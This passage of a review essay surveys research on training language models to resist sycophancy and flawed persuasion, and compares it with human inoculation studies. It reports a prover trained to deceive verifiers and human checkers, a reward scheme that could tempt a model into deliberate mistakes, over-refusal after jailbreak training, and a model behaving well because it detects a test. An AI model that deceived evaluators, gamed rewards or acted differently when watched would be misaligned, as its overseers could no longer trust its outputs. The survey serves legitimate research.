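| Accept only | Always right | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | Right half the time | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved both rates, so it did more than make the model more or less willing to change its answer. If we treat each response to a challenge as a yes-or-no decision, d′ rises from about 0.4 to 1.3. This calculation is rough because a model can also fail by giving a third answer or none.

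A challenger who was always wrong taught the model to reject nearly everything, but didn't make it better at resisting wrong challenges. A challenger who was always right had less effect. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that it generally made models better at accepting corrections, but only the 70B model accepted them more often than before. The two smaller models, which already gave in easily, accepted them slightly less often.

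Training with a challenger who is right half the time is a reasonable default for a designer who doesn't know how often users will be right, but it suits some users better than others. If 90 of every 100 challenges were right, a model trained this way would handle about 70 correctly, while a model that always gave in would handle 90 correctly.

In another test, the model answered a trivia question and the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" without giving a reason. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent. The balanced model scored 73.2 per cent before the challenge and 73.4 after it. The resist-only models' accuracy also held steady, but at about 44 per cent, because some of the training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions.

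Balanced training made the smaller models less accurate even before any challenge. Llama 3.1 8B's initial accuracy fell from 61.6 to 54.7 per cent, a larger drop than the 2 points that the challenge then caused.

The 70B model also became a better discussion partner. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia with the 8B model, the pair scored 8.7 points lower if the larger model answered first, because it then also received objections first. Balanced training removed most of this difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7 to 74.2 per cent.

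### What makes the model switch

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested what makes the balanced model change its answer, using cases where the 8B version either kept its own answer or adopted its opponent's. They predicted each outcome from six features, including the probability the model assigned to each answer, how confident each speaker sounded and whether the new answer was correct. The predictions were right 96.4 per cent of the time with all six features and 95.9 per cent with only the two probabilities. The model switches when it assigns the other answer a higher probability than its own, and the speaker's apparent confidence makes little difference.

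This is better than yielding to whoever sounds surest. But the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers measured the probabilities before or after the model read the opposing argument. If they measured them afterward, the result is close to circular, because a model about to give an answer will assign that answer a high probability. If they measured them beforehand, the argument contributed very little, and the model relied mainly on what it already knew.

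Judging answers by how plausible the model rates them works well for trivia, because the right answer usually appears in the training data more often than any particular wrong one. It will probably work badly for claims that are true but new. If a user names the winner of an election held after the model's training ended, the model will rate that answer as implausible, but it should accept the answer if the evidence is good. The opposite failure is accepting a falsehood because it sounds right.

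The paper's appendix contains some evidence of this second failure. In a separate test, an opponent argued for falsehoods over several rounds. Balanced training cut the 70B model's average rate of adopting them from 60.8 to 22.7 per cent. But on the questions from TruthfulQA, which concern common misconceptions, Mistral 7B's rate rose from 31.1 to 55.2 per cent after balanced training. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 32.8 to 44.8 per cent, though its runs varied widely. The 70B model's rate fell from 38.5 to 27.5 per cent. Teaching a model to trust its own sense of plausibility will probably help most when that sense is already good.

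Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that resistance to persuasion could make models "stubborn" and harder to control. They trained models on factual questions, where stubbornness leads to a wrong answer. It would do more harm if models also resisted legitimate instructions from developers or users, but none of the paper's tests covers that. The researchers also point out that a model may say it agrees without being persuaded.

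### Three rounds of persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer arguments and to questions about safety. A model answers a multiple-choice question and then hears three successive appeals for a different answer, which is wrong if the model started out right and correct if it started out wrong. Misleading and correct appeals use the same techniques, such as citing evidence, invoking an authority or appealing to emotion, so the model can learn little about an appeal's truth from its style.

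The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B either on misleading appeals alone or on both misleading and correct ones. They also tried simply instructing it to accept correct information and resist errors. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after three appeals. The last column gives d′, calculated from these rates.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | d′ |
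|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.41 |
| Knowledge | Misleading appeals only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.44 |
| Knowledge | Both kinds | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.00 |
| Safety | Misleading appeals only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| Safety | Both kinds | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.61 |

On knowledge questions, the untrained model accepted almost every challenge and the resist-only model rejected almost every one, but their judgement did not really differ. Balanced training helped only a little, and the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers. The instruction barely changed its behaviour.

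The safety results are far better, perhaps because those questions are easier to judge without following the argument. The right answer is the safe one, so a model can reject the option the challenger recommends if it seems dangerous. The trained model had clearly learned something about the options themselves, since its accuracy before any appeal rose from 72 to 89 per cent. Such a shortcut helps with safety questions but not with a disputed date or a proof.

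Tan, Chin and colleagues also compared the appeals on untrained models. When the challenger merely repeated an answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini corrected 78 per cent of their mistakes and abandoned 32 per cent of their right answers. Adding evidence raised these rates to 86 and 41 per cent. The increase was about as large when the evidence supported a falsehood, which suggests that the models responded more to the presence of evidence than to its quality. Both models are old, so the result might not hold for current ones.

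### When balanced training falls short

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports a less encouraging test of balanced training on four small models and four sets of questions. The training examples taught a model to keep a right answer when a user pushed back, to correct a wrong answer when given a note containing evidence, or to do both.

As usual, training for resistance alone also made models less likely to correct their answers when given evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, yielding to unsupported challenges fell by 33 points, and correction from evidence fell by about 50. Training both abilities together reduced this conflict but didn't remove it. The two abilities failed to improve together on one of the four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on two for Llama 3.2 3B, and on three for Qwen3 8B.

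Qwen3 was unusual because it rarely yielded before training. After training meant to make it resist pressure, it yielded more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. A designer could easily damage a model that already behaves well, so it makes sense to measure both faults before choosing a curriculum.

The researchers then looked inside the models and found that many of the same components drove both kinds of change. Pushing a model's internal activity towards yielding also tended to make the model more likely to accept evidence. If both behaviours come from a general readiness to change the answer, training against one will weaken the other.

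In *Room to Reconsider*, however, yielding and self-correction rose and fell together only when replies were too short for the model to finish reasoning. With longer replies, they no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect. Repeating the joint training with longer replies would show whether the conflict is built into the models or comes from making them answer before they finish reasoning.

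All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion instead of as a reference note, with average drops of 7 to 15 points. A curriculum that uses only reference notes may therefore not teach a model to take good arguments from users seriously.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the challenger's arguments. A model answers a science question and then receives an opposing, neutral or supportive comment. The comment doesn't contain the answer, and its tone is chosen at random, regardless of whether the model was right, so the model has to recheck its own work.

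It earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. These numbers set a bar for changing its mind. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right and q the chance that the new one is. The expected rewards are

keep: 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p)

switch: q − p − 0.1(1 − p − q)

Switching raises the expected reward only if q is more than about 1.45 times p, so the model should change its answer only when the new one is clearly more likely to be right. A larger penalty for staying wrong lowers this threshold. At a penalty of 0.4 it falls to 1.14, and Xu and colleagues did find that the model then abandoned more right answers. The model also corrected fewer wrong ones, which the lower threshold doesn't explain.

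They built up the method one component at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The figures below are shares of all questions, averaged over chemistry, biology and earth science.

| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for each kind of change, fully weighted | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
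| Same, with another model choosing the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong almost equally. Rewarding the change itself tripled the corrections and reduced the number of right answers abandoned. Xu and colleagues' headline result of 55.6 per cent includes a second model that reads the exchange and picks the final answer. With the second model, the system abandons more right answers than the original model did. The version without it is better evidence about the effect of training.

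Rewarding a model more for fixing a mistake than for being right throughout could teach it to make mistakes on purpose. Xu and colleagues train mainly on the reply to criticism, which removes most of this incentive, and the 9B model's first answers didn't get worse. A bigger limitation is that the comments contain no reasons, so the model learns to reconsider under pressure but can't learn to tell a good argument from a bad one.

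Reinforcement learning also did better than imitation in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. Three models trained with its method, SMART, accepted between 64.8 and 79.6 per cent of valid corrections, well above the rates for models fine-tuned to resist.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training avoids the question of who is right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions from Google DeepMind. The model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark in which the user says they prefer a different, incorrect answer. One version trains the model to write the same reply as before. The other trains it to keep its internal activity close to what it was without the remark.

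The model supplies its own target, so no answer key is needed. If the target is wrong, training teaches the model to repeat its mistake consistently.

The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Before | Same reply | Same internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
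| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the plain questions stayed within about 3 points of its starting level when the model was trained on its own replies. When the researchers used old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent.

The test includes only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether the model still accepts correct ones. If consistency training worked perfectly, a correct suggestion would have no effect. That is sensible when the user says "I like answer A" and gives no reason, but a model that learned to ignore a user's expertise or evidence in the same way would have a serious fault.

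Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. Their jailbreak experiments did test for this, and the results give some reason for concern. Training Gemini to give the same reply with or without the jailbreak text cut attack success on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that looked suspicious. The researchers hadn't included examples to prevent this, and they expect adding some would help. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be examples in which the user's remark contains a good reason to change the answer.

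### Helpful and deceptive provers

In a prover-verifier game, the designer decides when the trainer is honest. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large OpenAI model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded more for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded more for convincing solutions that were wrong. The verifier is the learner here, and it has to judge each solution without being told which role produced it.

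In each round of training, the verifier starts from scratch and learns from solutions by all the provers so far, half of them right and half wrong. The prover then learns to convince the new verifier. Including solutions from earlier provers helps the verifier stay robust to their tricks.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers solely to deceive them. The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack found a weakness within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of that compute remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

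Making the verifier bigger didn't always help, since one as large as the prover failed to become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If the first explanation is right, self-play has a weakness here, because a copy of the learner could easily predict which false arguments the learner will believe.

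The effects extended to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Even so, the game evidently produces a skilled deceiver as well as a good explainer, and a developer would have to decide what to do with the deceiver afterwards.

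The helpful prover also solved only about 60 per cent of problems, compared with about 80 per cent for a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, have one model solve the problem and a "translator" rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. The translated solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver's originals. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game reached only 22.3 per cent, though they note that its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have contributed. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

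More recent models can resist some deceptive arguments without this training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These low rates are encouraging, but judging Haiku's resistance also requires knowing how often it accepts correct arguments.

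### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these methods require a known right answer, either to score replies or to decide which challenges are true. Many of the arguments people have with models are about ethics, politics, business plans or the quality of an essay, where there is no answer key.

The simplest option is to train on questions with an answer key and hope the skill transfers to questions without one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found some transfer from trivia to yes-or-no commonsense questions, where speaking order changed a pair's accuracy by 5.3 points before balanced training and 0.8 points after it. But those questions also have definite answers, so they are still close to the training questions.

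Human ratings could replace the answer key, but people often prefer to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a particular bias in ratings predicts when a reward model will favour agreement over correctness. A weaker judge could score the arguments instead, but *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can learn to mislead evaluators who can't fully check a claim. Prover-verifier games avoid this by training the verifier on known answers, which the designer doesn't have here.

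*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that economists use for subjective questions. A respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. One part of the score rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and the other rewards accurate predictions. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on both parts reduced its sycophancy score by 0.19 and raised its accuracy when a user's statement was present by 0.13, although the reward never used the correct answers.

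Rewarding only surprisingly common answers instead raised sycophancy by 0.24 and lowered accuracy by 0.29. With a different prompt, the same reward appeared to reduce sycophancy, but accuracy fell by 0.25. The model was giving identical answers with and without the user's statement, so it never flipped, and this scored as an improvement. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had an answer key for the test. The method also needs a source of independent opinions, and copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

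Researchers can also measure how much an answer depends on how the user frames the question. *SWAY* (2026) does this for moral judgements, preferences and debates by comparing a model's responses to questions that presuppose opposite views, and it suggests using the measure in training. It also reports that merely instructing Claude Haiku and Claude Opus not to be sycophantic made them over-correct and disagree with users more than before. A training reward based on framing could, like consistency training, teach models to disregard the reasons users give.

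A designer could instead score how a model responds to the quality of an argument. For example, they could take a sound argument about a business plan and write a second version with a false premise or a missing step. The model should change its view more after reading the sound version, whichever plan turns out to be best. The designer could also include weak arguments for conclusions the model already finds plausible and strong arguments for conclusions it doesn't, which would make it harder for the model to score well by relying on its prior opinion. Someone would still have to check that each argument is sound or flawed as labeled, but that is often easier than settling the question.

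## Laboratory studies of inoculation in adults

Psychologists were training people to resist persuasion long before anyone trained language models to do so. The early experimenters had no answer key for when people should resist an argument, so they chose beliefs that almost nobody questioned. They considered the training successful if people still held the belief after hearing a case against it.

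### The 1961 experiment

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis introduced inoculation theory in 1961 with an experiment on what they called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them challenged. One example is that it is good to brush your teeth often. They expected truisms to be easy to overturn, because people have never practised defending them and see no reason to start.

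The researchers used four truisms, one of which was that antibiotics had, almost without exception, been of great importance to mankind. For some beliefs, students received a supportive defence, which gave only arguments in favour. For others, they received a refutational defence, which raised some arguments against the belief and then answered them. Some students wrote the defence themselves and others read a prepared one. A few days later, they read strong attacks on these beliefs.

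The students rated each belief after the defence and again after the attack, on a 15-point scale where 13 to 15 meant "definitely true". Ratings fell less for beliefs with a refutational defence than for beliefs with a supportive defence or none. Reading and writing gave similar results, so McGuire and Papageorgis combined them.

Their report contains too few statistics to calculate the exact effect size. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, conservatively estimate it at f = 0.34 compared with the supportive defence and 0.43 compared with no defence. For two groups of equal size, f is half the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so these estimates correspond to differences of roughly 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations.

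Fransen and colleagues point out a flaw in the design. Each student received different treatments for different truisms, so one treatment could have affected another. A student who had just seen one truism attacked might have become warier about the rest, including those with no defence.

### Why the first attack was weak

In inoculation theory, the opposing arguments in a refutational defence make people realise that their belief is open to attack. This realisation, called threat, motivates them to defend the belief, and the refutation gives them material for doing so.

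The first attack has to be strong enough to rouse people's defences but too weak to overcome them. A strong attack with no answer would change their minds. This resembles the advice from reinforcement learning to choose an opponent that wins only some of the time. But the students received the answer along with the attack, while a model in that kind of training has to produce a successful defence itself before it can learn from one.

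McGuire (1961) thought that people's resistance to an argument they had already seen depended on how thoroughly the defence had refuted it. Resistance to a new argument, he thought, depended more on whether the earlier challenge had prompted them to look for reasons to support their belief. A supportive defence supplies such reasons, so McGuire predicted that combining it with a refutation would work better if the refutation came first, because people would then receive the supporting arguments just after discovering that they needed them.

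### A replication with 679 students

Fransen and colleagues preregistered a repeat of the experiment and ran it online with students from three Dutch universities. They kept the antibiotics truism and its original texts, and added a modern truism, that investing in education is very important. Each student received the same treatment for both truisms. The defences were essays of 700 to 800 words, and the attack came two to seven days later.

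The table gives average belief on the 15-point scale. The losses come from unrounded averages.

| Defence | Before the attack | After the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

The refutational essay prevented a little over a third of the loss seen in students with no defence, while the supportive essay prevented none. The refutational essay's advantage was f = 0.26 over the supportive essay and f = 0.21 over no defence. The advantage over no defence was about half the estimate for the original experiment.

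These losses make inoculation look somewhat better than the final beliefs do. Students who read the refutational essay started lower, probably because the weak attack had already moved some of them. After the strong attack, they were only 0.60 points above students with no defence and 0.54 above students with a supportive one, though both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

The exclusions may also have made inoculation look more effective than it was. Fransen and colleagues dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the defence. A student whose belief the weak attack had pushed below 10 would therefore have been dropped before the strong attack. The paper doesn't report how many of the 188 came from each group.

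Students with no defence lost 3.04 points on the education belief, and those with a refutational defence lost 1.74. The losses on the antibiotics belief were 1.40 and 1.06, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the 60-year-old antibiotics texts had become less credible.

Even on education, compared with students who had read nothing, those who had read the refutational essay rated the belief 0.61 points lower before the attack and 0.69 points higher after it. If the initial drop lasted, the essay would be worth reading only for someone with roughly an even chance or better of encountering the attack.

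In a pilot test, the original truisms received average ratings of 6.25 to 11.73, all below the 13 points that Fransen and colleagues required of a truism. Some of this doubt may be justified. Bacteria have become resistant to many antibiotics, so a student who doubts that the drugs' effects have been good "almost without exception" may know more than the students of 1961 did.

The experiment counts every drop in belief as a failure to resist, so it can't distinguish a student who was persuaded by a sound argument from one who gave in to a bad one. A two-sided version would attack half the beliefs with sound arguments and check whether inoculated people still changed their minds when they should.

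### Fifty-four tests of inoculation

In 2010, Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, it protected beliefs better than supportive messages or no treatment. Fransen and colleagues give the effect sizes as f = 0.11 against supportive messages and about 0.21 against no treatment. The advantage over supportive messages was less than half of what Fransen and colleagues found themselves, and only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis compared inoculation with supportive messages. Banas and Rains could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because none had reported enough statistics.

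Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some arguments also protects people from others. Banas and Rains found that messages refuting different arguments from those in the later attack worked as well as messages refuting the same ones. For a curriculum, this is the most encouraging result in the older research, since no trainer can rehearse every argument. But the new arguments still concerned the same belief, so the result doesn't show that people learned to judge arguments in general.

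The results for threat fit the theory less well. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when threat was greater. Comparing experiments is an imprecise test of this, because they differ in many other ways, and threat might matter only up to some modest level. Still, designers have little reason to expect that people will learn more from a more alarming practice attack.

Protection was about equal whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and it declined after two weeks. Earlier reviewers had expected it to rise at first, as people gathered arguments, and then fall. Fransen and colleagues exposed students to the attack within a week, so they did not test the later decline.

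### Playing the manipulator

Since about 2019, much of the research has moved from protecting particular beliefs to teaching people how misinformation works. Boston Review describes Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, as the most influential modern proponent of inoculation theory. He and his collaborators have tested online games and short videos that explain manipulation techniques before people encounter them, an approach called prebunking.

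In Bad News, a game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The player practises six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories, and earns a badge for each. People had played the game more than a million times by 2023. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers three techniques.

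These games have the learner play the attacker, much as self-play does with a model. McGuire's essays strengthened one belief by answering arguments against it, whereas games such as Bad News teach players to recognise a style of argument on any subject. Fransen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since a person may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it.

Researchers usually test the games by asking people to rate true and false news items before and after playing. In the first large study, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden in 2019, more than 14,000 players of Bad News rated three false items and two true ones. Ratings of each false item fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones changed by at most 0.04. The researchers wrote the false items to illustrate techniques from the game, whereas the true ones came from real news events.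 Players may therefore have learned to spot the techniques without getting better at spotting falsehoods. If so, they might believe a false report written in sober language and doubt an emotional report of a real disaster.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers on the two games to separate sensitivity from a general readiness to call items false.

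The sensitivity measure, the AUC, uses every point of the rating scale instead of a single cut-off. It is roughly the chance that a player rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

They measured the threshold with a quantity called B″D. If H is the share of true items that a person accepts and F is the share of false items that they accept, then

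B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

B″D runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the person calls more items false. It would rise from −0.45 to 0.45 for the imaginary person in the signal detection example, who became more suspicious without judging any better.

The table shows the averages before and after the games. Controls played Tetris or no game, and a dash means the experiment has no matching control group in the reanalysis.

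| Experiment | AUC, players | AUC, controls | B″D, players | B″D, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | 0.88 → 0.91 | – | −0.09 → 0.04 | – |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020, item set A | 0.75 → 0.78 | – | 0.21 → 0.36 | – |
| Same experiment, item set B | 0.83 → 0.84 | – | 0.14 → 0.17 | – |
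| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, second experiment | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2021, first study | 0.89 → 0.90 | – | 0.03 → 0.13 | – |
| Basol and colleagues, 2021, second study | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

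Players became more suspicious in every experiment. In the four experiments with control groups, players' response bias (B″D) rose by about 0.20 on average, compared with about 0.05 for the controls. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games did not improve players' ability to tell true items from false ones when the two were comparable.

"Did not improve" may be slightly too strong, because the players' AUC never fell and rose by 0.02 on average across the eight rows. For someone who began at 0.80, that would be a gain of about 0.1 in d′, which is tiny but might be real. The 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues had only 96 players in the reanalysis, and about 970 would be needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain as small as the one observed. The study with 13,564 players found a clear gain of 0.17 standard deviations, but it had no control group, and the increase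 in suspicion was more than twice as large.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of undergraduates at a Canadian university each repeated the 2020 experiment with new participants, 353 in all. The original experiment used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, too few to show much about belief in true news. The student teams used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones.

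All four teams found that the game lowered belief in false tweets, as Basol and colleagues had. But it lowered belief in true tweets almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones. Sensitivity didn't improve, and the data favoured no difference between players and controls by about eight to one. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but the other three found no reliable difference.

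Three quarters of the tweets were false, so becoming more suspicious of all tweets would have been enough to raise players' accuracy, but it would not have helped with a mostly true news feed.

Other experiments have produced better results. In 2023, Iyengar and colleagues reported that players in India became better at telling true headlines from fake ones. But the test used different headlines before and after the game, so unless the researchers swapped the sets for half of the players, the improvement could have come from an easier second set. Adding feedback exercises to Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square, also improved discernment, mainly because players recognised real news more accurately. That suggests a simple change to the curriculum, letting players practise on both true and false items and then telling them which were which.

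### Two meta-analyses that disagree

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. If the videos work, playing the manipulator can't be essential, since the videos only explain the techniques.

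The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports nearly the opposite. It combines individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and compares several kinds of training. Inoculation and media literacy lessons did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, but made them more inclined to judge information false.

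| | Sensitivity | Readiness to call items false |
|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, five papers | No gain with comparable items | Higher |
| Graham and colleagues, 353 people | No gain | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues, 33 experiments | Higher | No increase |
| The preprint, 30 experiments | No gain | Higher |

Both meta-analyses are large, so sample size can't settle this. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that Simchon and colleagues used only experiments from their own extended research group. He praises their open data and preregistration and says the analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But if all 33 experiments used false items with the same unrealistic giveaways, combining them would not correct the flaw. Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw. He also points to a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues,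 who collected their own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination.

But independence can't be the whole explanation, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also worked with data from van der Linden's group and still found a rise in suspicion. The two sides include different experiments and model the ratings differently. On balance, games and videos may improve judgement a little, at least with the kind of material they teach, but a designer shouldn't assume that they don't affect trust in true news.

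An experiment could narrow the disagreement by using equal numbers of true and false items, matched for emotional language and other signs of manipulation. Researchers from both camps would have to agree on the items beforehand. To do well, players would then have to judge whether a claim was true rather than react to its style.

In the preprint, paying people for accurate answers made them better at telling true news from false without making them more suspicious, even though they were taught nothing about misinformation. Apparently, many people could judge news better if they made more effort, and an adversarial trainer may be the wrong remedy for a lack of effort.

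### Telling people that an attack is coming

Inoculation researchers often create threat by forewarning people that someone is about to challenge their belief. In the terms used for trainers, this forewarning is a form of disclosure. Researchers can also omit it and create threat with an unexpected counterargument.

Warnings can cause over-resistance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The warning gave people a reason to be suspicious but no way to tell which headlines were misleading. A refutational defence is more specific because it names an argument and explains what is wrong with it.

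Players in the studies of games can also guess what the experiment is about, because they spend 15 minutes producing fake news and then rate the reliability of tweets. The control group, which plays Tetris, gets no such hint. Part of the fall in players' ratings could come from giving the answers they think the researchers want, or from caution that fades when they return to their own news feeds. A better control would be a game about fake news that looks just as educational but doesn't teach the techniques.

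This is the human equivalent of a model behaving well because it detects a test. To rule it out, researchers could wait some weeks and then include the same kinds of items in a seemingly unrelated survey.

### When the protected belief is false

McGuire's method protects whatever someone already believes, without checking whether the belief is true or the refutations are sound. In Fransen and colleagues' experiment, the refutational essays protected the students' beliefs. The researchers told the students at the end that they had designed all of the essays for the study and that the contents weren't based on the truth.

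A conspiracy theorist could therefore use the same method. A follower who hears a weak version of the official explanation, along with a confident reply to it, may be harder to persuade with a stronger version later. *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, cites research on using inoculation to protect politicians from attack messages and companies from accusations. A company has as much reason to inoculate its customers against true accusations as against false ones.

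The trainer's honesty matters in both the practice attack and the refutation. The attack can represent the opposing case fairly or caricature it, and the refutation can be sound or merely persuasive. A caricature with a glib reply might protect a belief as well as an honest exchange would, but it would probably leave people worse at recognising a good objection.

Misinformation games are safer in this respect because they don't tell players which side to take, but they can still be misused. A player who has learned that discrediting opponents is a standard trick may accuse every critic of their own party of using it, including critics who are right.

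### From people to models

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a short treatment changes how people answer soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about what people do later, when nobody has asked them to judge anything. A student can mark a belief two points lower on a 15-point scale and go on acting as before, and someone can rate a rumour as unreliable but pass it on because it is funny. Many participants were university students or volunteers who had chosen to play the game, and they may differ from the people most likely to be misled.

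Several parts of inoculation have no clear counterpart in model training. The clearest case is McGuire's explanation for resistance to new arguments, which is that a challenge motivates people to find more support for their belief. They can do that on their own in the days before the attack. A model's weights don't change between training updates, so any extra arguments would have to come from the training itself.

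People and models also forget differently. People's resistance declined after two weeks, but a model that nobody retrains will respond the same way a year later. A model loses old defences when further training overwrites them, so replaying past attacks can help. People may instead need a reminder after some time.

Cultural truisms are also hard to find for a language model. McGuire and Papageorgis chose beliefs that their students had hardly ever heard anyone dispute, but a model has usually read arguments against almost everything it can state. So it is more likely to need practice weighing objections than a first exposure to them.

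The system prompt is a closer parallel to forewarning. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, it mainly made models more or less cautious overall. Refutation can be adapted too. The examples that prepare MAGIC's attacker explain how each disguise works, and a developer could give the defender similar explanations, along with examples of harmless requests that look suspicious.

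## Developmental studies and school trials with children and adolescents

The adults in inoculation experiments already know that a speaker may be unreliable or may want something from them. Children learn this over several years, so a learner's age limits what a manipulative opponent can teach.

### What children can do at different ages

In the standard experiment on selective trust, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Both then offer information about something unfamiliar, and the experimenter records whom the child believes. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children prefer the more reliable informant from about the age of four. Distrusting both speakers doesn't help on this test, because one of them has been reliable.

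Preschoolers' trust in a speaker can depend on both the speaker's confidence and past accuracy. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing about two speakers' records agreed with the confident one in 58.8 per cent of trials. Children who had first heard the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals, while the other speaker got them right, agreed with the confident speaker only about 40 per cent of the time. Chance would be 50 per cent, so the children didn't rely heavily on either cue.

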